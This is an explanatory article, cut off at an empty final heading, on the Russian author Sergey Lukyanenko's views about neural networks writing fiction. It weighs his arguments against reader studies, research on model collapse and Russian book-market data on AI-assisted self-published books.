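# Sergey Lukyanenko on neural networks writing books and the future of authors

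## Who is Sergey Lukyanenko, and what has he done and said about machine-written fiction?

Sergey Lukyanenko (born 1968) is a Russian writer of science fiction and fantasy, best known abroad for *Night Watch* and its film version. He worked with a text-writing program earlier than most novelists did, supplying the plot in 2018 for a short story written by a neural network at Yandex, the Russian search company. A neural network is a program that learns patterns from examples, and in everyday Russian the word for it, *neyroset*, covers any artificial intelligence (AI) that produces text or pictures. Lukyanenko has commented on such programs several times since, mostly as a sceptic. He holds that they only compile what people have already made, but he expects them to find readers among people who want something light for the train.

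### Career

Lukyanenko comes from Karatau in Soviet Kazakhstan. In 1986 he entered the Alma-Ata State Medical Institute, where he specialised in psychotherapy. He started writing as a student, published his first story in 1988 and was earning money from fiction by 1992. He moved to Moscow in 1996. The names of his two LiveJournal blogs reflect his medical training. They come from fictional doctors, Livesey in *Treasure Island* and Pilyulkin in Nikolai Nosov's children's books.

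He made his name with two series. In *Labyrinth of Reflections* (1997) and its sequel *False Mirrors*, people with ordinary home computers enter a virtual city that feels entirely real to them, and the hero is one of the few who can leave it at will. *Night Watch* (1998) opened a series set in present-day Moscow, where two opposed camps of magicians and vampires keep an uneasy truce and police one another. The 2004 film earned more than $16 million in Russia, a record there at the time, and English translations of the books began appearing in 2006. Eurocon, the European science fiction convention, named him Europe's best author in 2003.

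In February 2022 Lukyanenko was the leading signatory of a writers' letter supporting Russia's invasion of Ukraine. That September the World Science Fiction Society passed a resolution condemning his views and asking the 2023 Worldcon in Chengdu to drop him as guest of honour. He still has admirers abroad, including Chen Qiufan, the Chinese co-author of *AI 2041*. Gastin (2026) reported in *Гость из будущего* that Chen called himself a Lukyanenko fan on a visit to Russia in November 2026.

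### How a language model writes a story

The programs are language models, which are neural networks that have learned from a large body of text to estimate what comes next. Given the text "The carriage stopped at the", the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary (in practice, often to fragments of words), perhaps 20% to "gate", 15% to "inn" and almost none to "therefore". The program picks one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. It writes a story by doing this many thousands of times. The basic procedure includes no separate plot outline, so the story's direction has to come from what the network learned in training or from a person.

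In 2018 and 2019 many text generators used long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, which read one word at a time and carry forward a summary of fixed size, so details from early in a text tend to fade. These networks could already imitate an author's style. Tikhonov and Yamshchikov (2018) used one to write poems in the manner of chosen authors, and the people they surveyed tended to match the poems to the right author. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, uses a newer design, the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer can refer back directly to any earlier word in the stretch of text it can process at once. OpenAI also trained its models on far more text and then on people's judgments of their answers, so a user can ask for a ghost story of a given length and get one, whereas earlier systems mostly continued whatever opening the user typed.

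### The Yandex story

Lukyanenko's collaboration with Yandex began as film publicity. In 2018 the television channel TV-3 was preparing for the premiere of *Gogol. Terrible Revenge*, a horror film with the nineteenth-century writer Nikolai Gogol as its hero, and decided to have a new story written in Gogol's style. The project was called NeuroGogol, and the story was titled *Durnoy dogovor* ("A Bad Bargain"). The fullest account is in *Нейросети в книгоиздательской индустрии* (Zimina, 2023), a survey of neural networks in book publishing by a professor at Moscow Polytechnic University.

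Yandex first trained a neural network on more than 30,000 books of Russian prose, because Gogol left far too little prose for a program to learn written Russian from him alone. It then trained the same network further on Gogol's works. This second stage, called fine-tuning, made the network more likely to choose his vocabulary and turns of phrase. Lukyanenko outlined the plot, and Yandex applied Gogol's style to the outline to produce a short horror story.

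Lukyanenko is credited with the events and the network with the sentences, but it is hard to tell how closely the actual work followed that division. Zimina does not explain how the network turned an outline into scenes, how many drafts it produced, or whether an editor chose among them and smoothed the transitions. Each of these would affect how much of the finished text is the machine's work. In her informed opinion, the imitation is so successful that readers cannot easily tell it from real Gogol, but she is one scholar and cites no blind comparison, in which readers judge texts without knowing who or what wrote them.

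The story was published before the film opened on 30 August 2018, but the exact date is unclear. *Gogol Terrible Revenge (2018)*, a page about the campaign on the portfolio site Behance, describes NeuroGogol as an instant hit online and credits it with a Tagline Award for the best PR campaign. According to Zimina, it was also shortlisted at the Red Apple advertising festival for the best use of modern technology in advertising. Both are advertising honours, so they show that the idea drew attention but not whether the story is good.

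Lukyanenko gave his own verdict as a joke. In Zimina's retelling, the good news was that the network needs a writer to think up the plot, and the bad news was that publishers sometimes bring out books worse than the network's. Zimina says that he wrote this on his blog, but her reference leads to a LiveJournal page under the account name luckyea77, which is neither of the two blogs named after doctors. The wording may well be accurate, but anyone who quotes it as Lukyanenko's own text should know that it is second-hand.

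### Pepperstein's half-and-half book

Four years later, another Russian author, the writer and artist Pavel Pepperstein, gave a neural network a much larger role. He shares the credit for *Trying to Wake Up* (2022) with "Neuro Pepperstein", a version of the language model ruGPT-3 from Sber, the state-controlled bank and technology group. The book's publisher, Individuum, had already issued a Russian edition of Daniel Susskind's *A World Without Work* in Yandex's machine translation, with corrections by a human editor and a cover made by a neural network.

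The book has 24 texts, half by Pepperstein and half by the model, and readers have to guess which are which. RUSSOFT's *Russian writer and neural network team up to compose 24 short stories* (2022) describes the method. The developers trained the model on Pepperstein's stories, fragments of an interview with him and classical literature. The model made several attempts at the stories, and Individuum's chief editor, Felix Sandalov, picked the most successful ones. The only other human work on them was proofreading.

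Lukyanenko decided what would happen in *A Bad Bargain* before the network wrote anything, whereas in Pepperstein's book the network produced the incidents as well as the prose, and Sandalov then threw out what failed. Pepperstein's book is the more demanding test of a machine's storytelling, but throwing out failures also makes that storytelling look better than it is. The size of this effect is unknown, since "several" attempts could mean three or thirty.

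Zimina also describes an experiment that suggests how much such help mattered at the time. The linguists Boris Orekhov and L. A. Karakuts-Borodina used a ruGPT model trained on samples of Vladimir Nabokov's writing. The model could imitate his style, but its fragments didn't form a single story, so they spliced the best ones together, edited the result and published it as "The Ghost". Writing in the first months of ChatGPT, Zimina concluded that networks could produce convincing short passages in a given style but still failed to construct long plots. Yandex had already divided the work this way in 2018, with a novelist doing the part the program could not do.

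The people involved disagreed about how well the machine wrote. Sandalov, who was selling the book, said that the machine's wit and storytelling were superior to those of many "protein-based writers", a claim close to Lukyanenko's joke about bad published books. Denis Filippov, chief executive of the Sber division that built the model, said more modestly that it could imitate and help writers without surpassing them. Pepperstein told interviewers that he liked the stories but "didn't feel like there was any resemblance" to his own. He found a certain emptiness in them and compared them to texts that people write under hypnosis. He also said they gave him the impression of a creature asleep and trying to wake, which inspired the title. His reaction contrasts with Zimina's praise for the imitation Gogol. Gogol could not be consulted, and a living author may notice differences that other readers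 miss.

### What Lukyanenko has said, and when

Most of Lukyanenko's remarks on AI survive in news reports. Those that bear on writing or reading, or that outlets have recently circulated as his view of AI, are these:

- 2018, after the Gogol project: a blog remark that the network needs a writer for the plot, as retold by Zimina.
- 2019, Kazan: a talk at the IoT & AI World Summit Russia, a technology congress, covered in Realnoe Vremya's *Sergey Lukyanenko*; AI art is a compilation of human works.
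- December 2025: an interview with the news agency TASS, retold by www1.ru; AI is reducing literature to mass entertainment.
- 23 October 2026: an interview with the site Nauka Mail, reported by Sokova (2026), in *ИИ оставит без работы*, for Regions.ru; people who hand their thinking to AI may lose the ability to read, write and reason.
- 30 October 2026: an interview with the news service Vesti, reported by Aleshin (2026), in *Станет уделом немногих*; reading is becoming a pursuit of the few.
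- November 2026, Moscow: remarks at the symposium "Creating the Future", reported on 13 November in Moskva 24's *Фантаст Лукьяненко* (2026); the world's population will fall tenfold in a century, and people are growing more dependent on AI.

No interview or post from 2022 to 2024 has turned up in which Lukyanenko discusses ChatGPT, so it is unclear what he thought of it in those years.

The Kazan report is the best of these sources for Lukyanenko's views on fiction because it quotes him at length, though in uneven English. It mentions the Yandex story only as one of the subjects of a 90-minute meeting, and gives no title or account of the work. Much of the talk was about other subjects. For example, he told the audience of engineers and programmers that he would not have a smart fridge in his home, and that he feared the power of corporations more than an Orwellian state.

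When Lukyanenko turned to neural networks at that meeting, members of the audience challenged his vocabulary, and they spent some 20 minutes working out what he meant by "neural network", "artificial intelligence", "consciousness" and "art". They settled that by "artificial intelligence" he meant a man-made consciousness like a human one, whereas engineers commonly use the term for programs that learn. This definition matters for reading everything else he has said. A sentence of his such as "artificial intelligence does not exist yet" would be compatible with the existence of very capable writing software, but a headline that drops the definition could easily make him sound as if he were denying that such software exists.

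The TASS interview is Lukyanenko's fullest statement on books since ChatGPT appeared, but the evidence for it is weaker. The www1.ru version is a short English summary that quotes two brief phrases and paraphrases the rest. It omits the interviewer's questions, so readers can't tell which points Lukyanenko raised himself and which he only agreed to. The broad position matches what he said in Kazan six years earlier, which is some reason to trust the summary on the essentials, but it is a poor basis for arguments about his exact words.

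The reports from autumn 2026 need a different kind of care because outlets repeat one another. The symposium took place on 12 and 13 November, the dates announced in Life.ru's *Китайский фантаст поэтично определил главный риск для поколения детей, выросших с ИИ* (2026). Two weeks later, Life.ru ran the population forecast again, citing the newspaper Vechernyaya Moskva, in *Фантаст Сергей Лукьяненко предрёк сокращение населения Земли в 10 раз из-за ИИ* (2026). A reader who saw only the later item could mistake it for a new statement. Its headline gives AI as the cause of the fall in population, but the reasoning in the article is mostly that families once needed many children to work the fields, whereas with robots one farmer could feed hundreds of people. The October interview with Nauka Mail focuses on pupils who copy their homework from a neural network and learn nothing from it. Neither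 the forecast nor the homework complaint is about fiction, so the TASS interview of December 2025 remains his most recent known statement on machine-written books.

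## Does Lukyanenko think a neural network can replace a writer, and is the argument sound?

Lukyanenko denies that a neural network can do the work of a real author, though he accepts that it can supply light reading to people who don't mind who wrote it. He argued this in Kazan in 2019 and, as far as the summaries show, repeated the argument to TASS in December 2025. The argument doesn't fully support his conclusion, because it depends on the word "original", which is hard to define in a way that excludes language models without also excluding most novelists.

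### The argument in steps

Pieced together from Realnoe Vremya's report of the Kazan talk and www1.ru's summary of the TASS interview, the argument runs as follows:

1. A neural network learns from works that people have made.
2. Its output is therefore a compilation of those works.
3. A compilation can be funny or even interesting, but "it is never original".
4. Full creativity is the criterion of mind, so a program that only compiles is imitating a mind.
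5. True creativity belongs to people alone, so a program cannot take a real author's place.

Neither report quotes him saying explicitly whether a neural network can replace a writer. That part of the conclusion is an inference from his view that creativity remains exclusively human.

The premise about learning is broadly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A language model can reproduce passages it has memorised, but it usually builds sentences word by word, and many of them have never appeared anywhere. So "compilation" has to mean that the plots, ideas and styles are second-hand, not that the text is cut and pasted, and human writers also learn those things from other people's books. Lukyanenko gave the Kazan audience a good example himself when he traced the smart home back to Ray Bradbury's 1950 story "There Will Come Soft Rains" and to a children's tale by Samuil Marshak, whose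 clever household objects include the magic tablecloth of folklore.

He also claimed in Kazan that AI cannot create "a really good composition" in painting, literature or music. A text can have either quality or originality without the other, so the two claims need different evidence.

### What "original" has to mean

The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity in *The Creative Mind* (1990) and later work. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity finds something new inside an existing style, as when a composer writes a new fugue that follows the rules of the form. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. One of Boden's examples of this third kind is Arnold Schoenberg, who gave up the home key around which Western composers had organised their music.

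Combinational creativity consists of recombining old material, as *Night Watch* does by putting vampires and magicians in present-day Moscow. The Gogol story Lukyanenko plotted for Yandex is an example of exploratory creativity, a new tale in an old style. If these kinds of work count as original, a compilation can be original and the argument fails.

If instead only transformation counts, Lukyanenko may be right about today's models, since nobody has shown that one has changed the rules of fiction. But the vast majority of novelists haven't changed them either, and their books still sell and deserve readers. A model's failure to meet this standard therefore doesn't show that it couldn't replace them.

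Readers may also call a book original because it comes from someone who has lived through something and wants to tell it. A program with no life behind it can't write an original book in this sense, however well it writes. This is a serious position and may be close to what Lukyanenko means, but it concerns a text's source rather than its qualities, so it gives no reason to expect that a reader who doesn't know the source will notice anything missing.

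### What readers chose when they did not know the author

Blind comparisons test the claim about quality. The most informative is in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). The researchers asked 28 writers from leading American MFA programmes in creative writing to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. They gave language models the same task under two conditions. In one, the models had only instructions and examples. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT separately for each of 30 of the authors, using that author's complete works.

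The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of excerpts, one human and one machine-made. No writer judged their own work. For each pair, everyone chose which excerpt was closer to the author's style and which was better written. The results below are odds ratios, the odds of choosing the machine's excerpt relative to the odds of choosing the human one. A value of 1 means no preference, and a value below 1 favours the human writer.

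| Readers | Question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained writers | Closer in style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| MFA-trained writers | Better written | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| General readers | Closer in style | 1.06 | 16.65 |
| General readers | Better written | 1.82 | 5.42 |

The trained writers strongly preferred human work until the model was fine-tuned on the author's books, and then their preference reversed. On quality the reversal was modest, with an estimated 58% chance that they would pick the fine-tuned AI, compared with 70% for general readers. Fine-tuning also removed much of what makes machine prose detectable. A detection program flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

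General readers liked the machine's prose even before fine-tuning, but they hardly agreed with one another about which excerpts were better. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on quality was 0.08 before fine-tuning and 0.12 after, compared with 0.41 and 0.67 for the trained writers. The general readers' preference is therefore an average over very different tastes.

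These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI cannot produce a really good piece of writing, at least at the length of a page or two. They are much weaker evidence against the claim about originality, because every machine excerpt was an imitation by design and the prompt specified its content. The machine excerpts that the trained writers preferred also came from models trained on the author being imitated. Lukyanenko could accept every figure in the table and still call the machine excerpts well-done compilation. The human writers were also imitating someone else, so the experiment did not compare the machine with authors working in their own voices.

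*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports simpler figures. Experts chose the human text in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and the AI text in 62% after it. The paper describes 28 writers, 50 authors and the same two conditions, so it appears to report the same experiment and shouldn't count as a replication. It adds interviews with 21 of the writers, who learned that they had preferred a machine's work. Many lost confidence in their own judgment. Some came to see the purpose of writing in process and intention instead of the quality of the result. Lukyanenko's argument seems to depend on the same shift from the text to its source.

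Earlier experiments had produced conflicting results, which varied largely with who was judging. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists five such experiments. In two, ordinary readers rated AI's writing above that of human writers, in one case writers as eminent as Shakespeare. Literary experts in two others rated it below the work of professional writers. The fifth used a language model as the judge and found a tie.

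For longer texts, the closest evidence comes from translation. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), keen readers compared human and machine translations of 8,000-word book excerpts. They chose the human version in 522 of 772 close-reading judgments. When they simply read the excerpts through, they chose it in 19 of 30 judgments, a margin too small to be statistically reliable. They praised the human versions for immersion and naturalness. Both versions tell the same story, so the test provides little evidence about whether a model can invent one. None of these comparisons used original Russian prose or a complete novel, so they don't test the kind of book Lukyanenko writes.

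### Where machine plots look alike

The best evidence for Lukyanenko's argument comes from *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026), a study of plots. The researchers took 10,272 published short stories and had a language model work out the premise of each. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then wrote their own stories from those premises. The resulting collection has 61,608 stories, averaging 4,753 words. Another model answered 304 questions about each story, such as how often the narrative jumps in time and whether the hero's choice or an outside event resolves the plot. People who checked a sample of the answers mostly agreed with the model.

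A classifier that used only the questions about narrative, not style, separated human from machine stories with a score of 93.2 out of 100. The machine stories tended to explain their themes and follow a single tidy plot line. Human stories had more flashbacks and more morally ambiguous choices. They also varied more than the stories from the five models, which resembled one another. Human stories averaged 0.71 on a scale of how unusual a story's combination of choices was, compared with 0.49 for machine stories.

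This supports a weaker version of "never original": left to themselves, models of early 2026 made more conventional choices than published human authors. The comparison is between averages, so it doesn't show the limit of what a model can do, and stronger models have appeared since. Rarity is also an imperfect measure of originality, since an odd plot can be a bad one and a flashback is a very old device. The human stories also borrowed more openly than the models' stories did, with explicit reference to other named works among their most typical features.

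The result also suggests that fine-tuning a model on an author's prose may not be enough to replace the author. Russell and colleagues edited machine-written stories to change their style, but the stories could still be identified by their narrative features. Yandex worked around this weakness in 2018 by taking its plot from a novelist, and the weakness was still measurable eight years later.

Some of the sameness comes from the people giving the instructions. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of more than 500,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations, found that over a third involved generating some kind of fiction. Heavy users accounted for much of it, and some of them repeatedly asked for variations on the same story. They were asking for what Lukyanenko, in www1.ru's version, criticises in machine prose, an "endless chewing of the already existing".

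### A new result in mathematics

According to the same summary, Lukyanenko says that AI cannot create anything truly new. As a general claim, this is false. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős proposed that this maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points, about as fast as in a suitably scaled square grid. The model proved that other arrangements have substantially more such pairs. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

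The model had learned from human mathematics and may well have combined known techniques, but nobody had known the result before, so it wasn't in anything the model had learned from. Learning from human work therefore doesn't limit a program to what people have already found, and Lukyanenko's inference doesn't hold as a general rule.

Fiction could still be an exception. Mathematicians can check whether a proof is correct and new, and developers can train a model on problems with checkable answers and discard its failures automatically. No comparable check exists for a novel. Boris Orekhov, one of the linguists behind the Nabokov experiment, draws a similar contrast in *Прерванный диалог* (2024). He points out that AI engineers measure success by countable criteria, and he distinguishes writing literature from games such as chess. He judged at the time that computers had largely mastered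 standardised genres of text but still had noticeable problems with artistic ones.

### Do models get worse by learning from one another?

Lukyanenko told TASS that neural networks have begun to learn from texts by other AIs as well as by people, and that quality is gradually falling as a result. Researchers call an extreme form of this decline "model collapse". *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) is the standard demonstration. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a replacement set of texts, trained the next model on those, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

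Rare phrases disappear first when one model learns from another's output. Suppose a phrase makes up one in every 1,000 phrases, and a model generates 1,000 phrases to train its successor. The chance that the phrase never appears is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If it doesn't appear, the successor has no example to learn from, and later generations are unlikely to recover it. Common phrases survive, so the prose drifts towards the average, which is the part of the theory that matters most to a writer worried about originality.

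The result depends on discarding the human texts. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original data in each round, the damage was minor. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) studied the more realistic case in which new machine text is added to the old human text. In a simplified mathematical model, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replace the old each time. If the data accumulate, the error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times its initial value. Their experiments with small language models trained on children's stories showed the same pattern.

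The reply has limits. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) showed that in some theoretical settings even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. In practice, though, developers have deliberately used machine-written text with good results. Microsoft's Phi-4 (2024), trained largely on carefully selected synthetic data, beat GPT-4o, which had generated much of that data, on science and mathematics tests.

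Models have continued to improve since 2024 while machine text has spread across the internet, so Lukyanenko's claim of a general decline is wrong so far. Their fiction could still be losing variety, which mathematics tests would not reveal, and the models in *StoryScope* did write alike. But that study doesn't show why, and training on the answers people prefer could have the same effect without any machine text in the data.

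### The forecast of 2019

Lukyanenko believed artificial intelligence people could talk with and hear would not come for another 20–30 years, because "we haven't completely understood the nature of mind yet". He told his listeners in Kazan that some of them might expect it within a couple of years.

Taken literally, the forecast failed in about three years. ChatGPT could hold a typed conversation in November 2022, and OpenAI gave it a voice the following year. But Lukyanenko meant a humanlike consciousness, which he was ruling out until some time between 2039 and 2049. That forecast is still open, and it may stay open because scientists have no agreed test for consciousness. His reason looks weaker now, since engineers built programs that converse fluently without first working out what a mind is. Nobody knows whether consciousness would require that understanding.

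Lukyanenko's test for a mind, full creativity, creates two problems for his argument. In Kazan he inferred that AI has no mind because it lacks creativity. In www1.ru's summary he seems to reason the other way, that AI can only combine and not create because it remains a machine. Relying on both arguments would be circular. The test also commits him to saying that any program that writes something original and good has a mind. Many people would sooner conclude that good writing doesn't prove the presence of a mind.

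By autumn 2026 his warnings no longer depended on machines becoming conscious. Sokova reported that he told Nauka Mail the main danger was people voluntarily giving up intellectual work, not a machine uprising. According to Life.ru, he again spoke of 20–30 years at the November symposium, this time as the period within which dependence on machines could become a serious problem.

Chen Qiufan, speaking at the same symposium, was more open to a machine author. Asked whether AI would become a great science fiction writer, he said this was possible some day but not in the next ten years, according to RIA Novosti's *Китайский фантаст предположил, когда ИИ может стать великим писателем* (2026). At a Beijing forum in December 2024, Liu Cixin, who wrote *The Three-Body Problem*, said AI might have "strong writing ability" in five to ten years, according to China Daily's *Authors say AI has uncertain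 future in writing* (2025). The two forecasts are compatible, because AI could have strong writing ability without being a great writer.

Chen's reason for doubt was that AI has no intentions of its own and does nothing until someone prompts it. This is a stronger argument against calling a program an author than against expecting a good book from it. Human writers also work on commission, and Lukyanenko plotted *A Bad Bargain* for a television channel's publicity campaign. Chen left open whether such a story would have a single non-human author or collective authorship that included the people behind the model.

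## What does Lukyanenko expect to happen to genre fiction, its authors and its readers?

Lukyanenko expects machine-written books to find a place in mass-market fiction (genre novels written quickly for entertainment) because he thinks many of its readers don't care who the author is. Unlike his argument about compilation, this forecast doesn't depend on whether a machine can create anything new. A program without original ideas could still supply the market if its books were cheap to produce and good enough to read on a journey. Russian sales figures give the forecast little support so far, though they probably miss many of the relevant books.

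### Which authors he has in mind

According to www1.ru's summary of the December 2025 TASS interview, Lukyanenko doubted the sincerity and value of work by authors who release one or two books a month. He said they often do this with co-authors or algorithms, and that volume then matters more than the idea. He accepted that such books have an audience of people who want "reading for the subway or train", and said these readers no longer care whether a person, a group of authors or a neural network wrote the text.

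His reasoning implies that machines will take over this market, though the summary doesn't quote him predicting it. If readers don't care who wrote a book, a machine's book only has to be acceptable and cheaper to produce. The fastest authors would then be the most exposed, since speed is their main advantage and a language model can draft a novel in hours.

Lukyanenko must mean only some genre fiction, because he writes long, popular genre series himself. He seems to be judging by pace, outside help and the reader's purpose, but none of these separates the two groups cleanly. Georges Simenon wrote many of his Maigret novels in under two weeks each. *Day Watch*, the second book in Lukyanenko's best-known series, has a co-author, Vladimir Vasilyev, and plenty of people must have read *Night Watch* on the metro.

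Two other Russian novelists differ slightly on which writers AI can replace. Mamonova (2026) reports in *Эксперт: искусственный интеллект станет инструментом для массовой литературы*, for Vesti, that Yana Vagner, who wrote *Vongozero*, told TASS that AI would become a tool for mass literature without replacing real authors. Shamil Idiatullin judges books by their effect on the reader. He says in Realnoe Vremya's *Shamil Idiatullin* that good books raise painful questions, while people who write comfortable ones are "replaceable by any neural network". His test is better than counting books per month, because writing speed doesn't determine whether a book is comfortable or disturbing. It is also harder to apply, since the same novel may trouble one reader and amuse another.

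Sales rankings put Lukyanenko in the same market as the fast producers. He came third by revenue in the first half of 2026 among authors at Litres, the largest company in Russia's digital book trade, according to its presentation *Итоги и тенденции рынка цифровой книги в России* (Anuryev, 2026). The two ahead of him, Serzh Vinterkey and Alex Klyuchevskoy, are "digital authors", who publish mainly online. Roman Prokofiev, in fourth place, had the tenth and eleventh volumes of one series, both dated 2026, among the 30 top-earning books. The ranking is not evidence that any of these authors uses AI, but it does suggest that if machines take over fast serial fiction, they will compete with Lukyanenko for Litres customers.

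### How many authors use AI

The fast producers mostly self-publish, releasing books on online platforms without a publishing house. The Russian trade calls this *samizdat*, after the Soviet practice of circulating banned texts privately. Anuryev puts its sales at 5.353 billion roubles for the first half of 2026, up 26% in a year, or 46% of all digital book sales.

In a July Vesti report, *Читатели объяснили, почему они против созданных ИИ книг*, Telyashev (2026) states that more than half of self-publishing authors already use generative models when working on their books. He attributes this to "the largest book service", presumably Litres, but gives no sample size, date or question wording. His companion piece of the same day, *Искусственный интеллект может без спроса учиться на авторских текстах* (2026), repeats the sentence without these details, so the two reports count as one source.

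The share of authors who use neural networks depends heavily on what counts as use. The self-publishing service Rideró surveyed its authors in May and June 2025, and more than 30% said they used neural networks when working on a book. They did so most often to correct mistakes and make illustrations, according to the Ministry of Digital Development's annual report on the book trade, *Книжный рынок России* (2026). That figure would include an author who asks a program to find missing commas as well as one who asks it for 20 chapters. The rise from 30% to "more than half" may be real, but the two figures probably come from different groups of authors answering different questions.

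Publishers Weekly (2025) reported on an American survey of 1,481 working writers, commissioned by the agency Gotham Ghostwriters, in which 61% used AI tools but only 7% had published AI-generated text. Most of the respondents were not novelists, and the 291 fiction authors were much warier of AI than the rest. Russian self-publishers may behave differently, especially those under pressure to release a new instalment every few weeks.

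At the other extreme, the crime writer Anna Litvinova told Vesti that AI generates 80% of Russian self-published work, though she gave no source for the figure. She also said that only a thoroughly bored person would read a book written by AI. Readers are spending more on self-published books every year, so both claims can be true only if the AI-generated 80% earns very little.

### What AI books earn

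Open Systems (2026) reports in *«Литрес»: продажи книг, написанных с помощью ИИ, выросла втрое* that Litres's revenue from AI-assisted works by digital authors grew 3.2 times in a year and passed 5 million roubles in the first half of 2026. That is less than 0.1% of what readers spent on self-published books in those six months. Even if the true revenue were 50 times larger, it would still be under 5% of that spending.

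The true figure could well be larger, because the reported one comes from an analysis of only 100 authors. If Litres depends on authors to say that a book is AI-assisted, it will also miss any who keep quiet for fear of losing readers. The reported figure is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the whole market.

The same analysis suggests that such authors earned an average of 50,000 roubles each in half a year (five million roubles among 100 authors), before Litres took its share. They had published "at least 150 books" in that time, but the Russian is unclear on whether this means each of them or all of them together. If each published 150, that is 25 books a month per author, far beyond the pace Lukyanenko complained about. An average book would then have brought in about 330 roubles, roughly the price of one and a half e-books on Litres. If they published 150 between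 them, the average was about 33,000 roubles a book.

Litres's other results are some evidence against the idea that light fiction is the first to suffer. Its revenue from fantasy rose 12% and from science fiction 14% in the year to the first half of 2026, while revenue from business books fell 28% and from self-development 19%. Anuryev attributes the decline in non-fiction partly to the spread of summaries and AI services, and partly to high prices and the move to subscriptions. The role of AI makes sense, since readers can ask a chatbot for advice on managing a team instead of buying a book, but can't yet get the next volume of a favourite series that way.

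### Do readers care who wrote the book?

Survey results on Russian readers differ, partly because the questions differ. In August 2026, Litres and the research agency Magram MR found that 60% of more than 1,100 Russians felt positive about AI-created content, according to CNews' *60% россиян положительно относятся к контенту, созданному ИИ* (2026). In November, the streaming service KION Music and the media project Hi-Tech Mail reported that more than half of Russians opposed the use of AI in art, according to CNews' *Более половины россиян против применения ИИ в искусстве* (2026). A person could consistently give both answers if they enjoyed AI-made pictures in a messaging app but disliked the idea of an AI-written novel.

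Yevgeny Kapyev, head of the large publishing house Eksmo, told TASS in July that Russians take a negative view of books written by AI (Shenshakov, 2026, *Стало известно отношение россиян к написанным ИИ книгам*, Lenta.ru). Eksmo depends on human authors, and Litres profits from AI-narrated audiobooks, so each company has an interest in what it reports about readers' attitudes.

One woman in a bookshop told Vesti's reporters that she would have rejected an AI book at once if she had known beforehand, and another said she wanted to see a person's soul. These are anecdotes from people who had gone to a bookshop, who are hardly the indifferent commuters Lukyanenko described. The first woman's objection also depends on knowing that AI wrote the book, and general readers often preferred the machine's prose in the blind comparisons of short excerpts. People who object strongly to AI books may still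 buy them if nobody tells them how the books were written.

Readers' habits are better evidence than their opinions about AI. In April 2026 the bookshop chain Chitai-gorod and the agency Lampa surveyed more than 700 Russians. According to the ministry's report, two-thirds choose books by a favourite author's name or because the books continue a series they like. Choosing by name could mean that readers care who wrote the book, which would contradict Lukyanenko, but a name can also work as a brand. A reader who wants another Vinterkey wants the same hero and the same pleasures, and might not notice or mind if a team or a program had written the latest volume under that name.

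Subscriptions may also make readers care less about who wrote a book. They made up 42% of Russia's digital book market in the first half of 2026. In 2025 Litres introduced a subscription called "Light Reading" at 199 roubles a month, less than the average price of a single e-book. A subscriber who dislikes the first chapter can open another book without paying more, and so has less reason to check the author in advance. Lukyanenko's view of the train reader is most plausible for subscribers, but the surveys don't separate them from people who buy books one at a time.

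### What happens to authors' incomes

Machine-written books could reduce authors' incomes even if few people enjoy them, because they compete for readers' attention. *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a paper from the American National Bureau of Economic Research, charts the rise in monthly e-book releases on Amazon from about 120,000 in late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to 140,000–150,000 through 2023, and higher after that. According to Realnoe Vremya, the American science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* closed to submissions in early 2023 after AI wrote about 500 of the 1,200 stories it received in a month. The AI stories were easy to recognise, but the closure shut out human writers too.

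In Russia the supply of books is growing quickly, and so far demand has kept up. Litres's catalogue grew by 37% in 2025, to about 1.7 million titles, while the number of digital books bought, read or listened to rose 45%. The catalogue includes 84,078 AI-narrated audiobooks, so some of its growth comes from new recordings of existing texts. Anuryev now warns that the core audience is stable and that sources of new readers are running out. If so, new books will increasingly take readers from other books.

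Many self-published authors had little income to lose. Rideró paid its authors slightly more than 54 million roubles in royalties in 2025 and has 187,335 books on sale, which comes to about 290 roubles a book for the year. Royalty growth slowed from 53% to 17%, but Rideró attributes this to unusually heavy promotion of books by online marketplaces in 2024, not to AI. Professionals who live on serial fiction have the most to lose, and Rideró's averages don't show what they earn.

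In the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work entirely*, 39% of the novelists surveyed said that generative AI had already reduced their income, and 51% thought it likely to replace their work entirely. These are the novelists' own impressions, and it is hard for an individual author to know why sales have fallen. Researchers at the Moscow university HSE estimate that creators in Russia could lose up to one trillion roubles by 2030, but that figure covers all the creative professions together and isn't a forecast for novelists.

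Sergei Litvinov, who writes with his sister Anna, complained to Vesti that a bill on AI development would let companies train models on their books without permission or payment. An author writing a long series has a practical reason to worry, because a model fine-tuned on the earlier volumes might produce a passable next one.

### Labels and the Writers' Union

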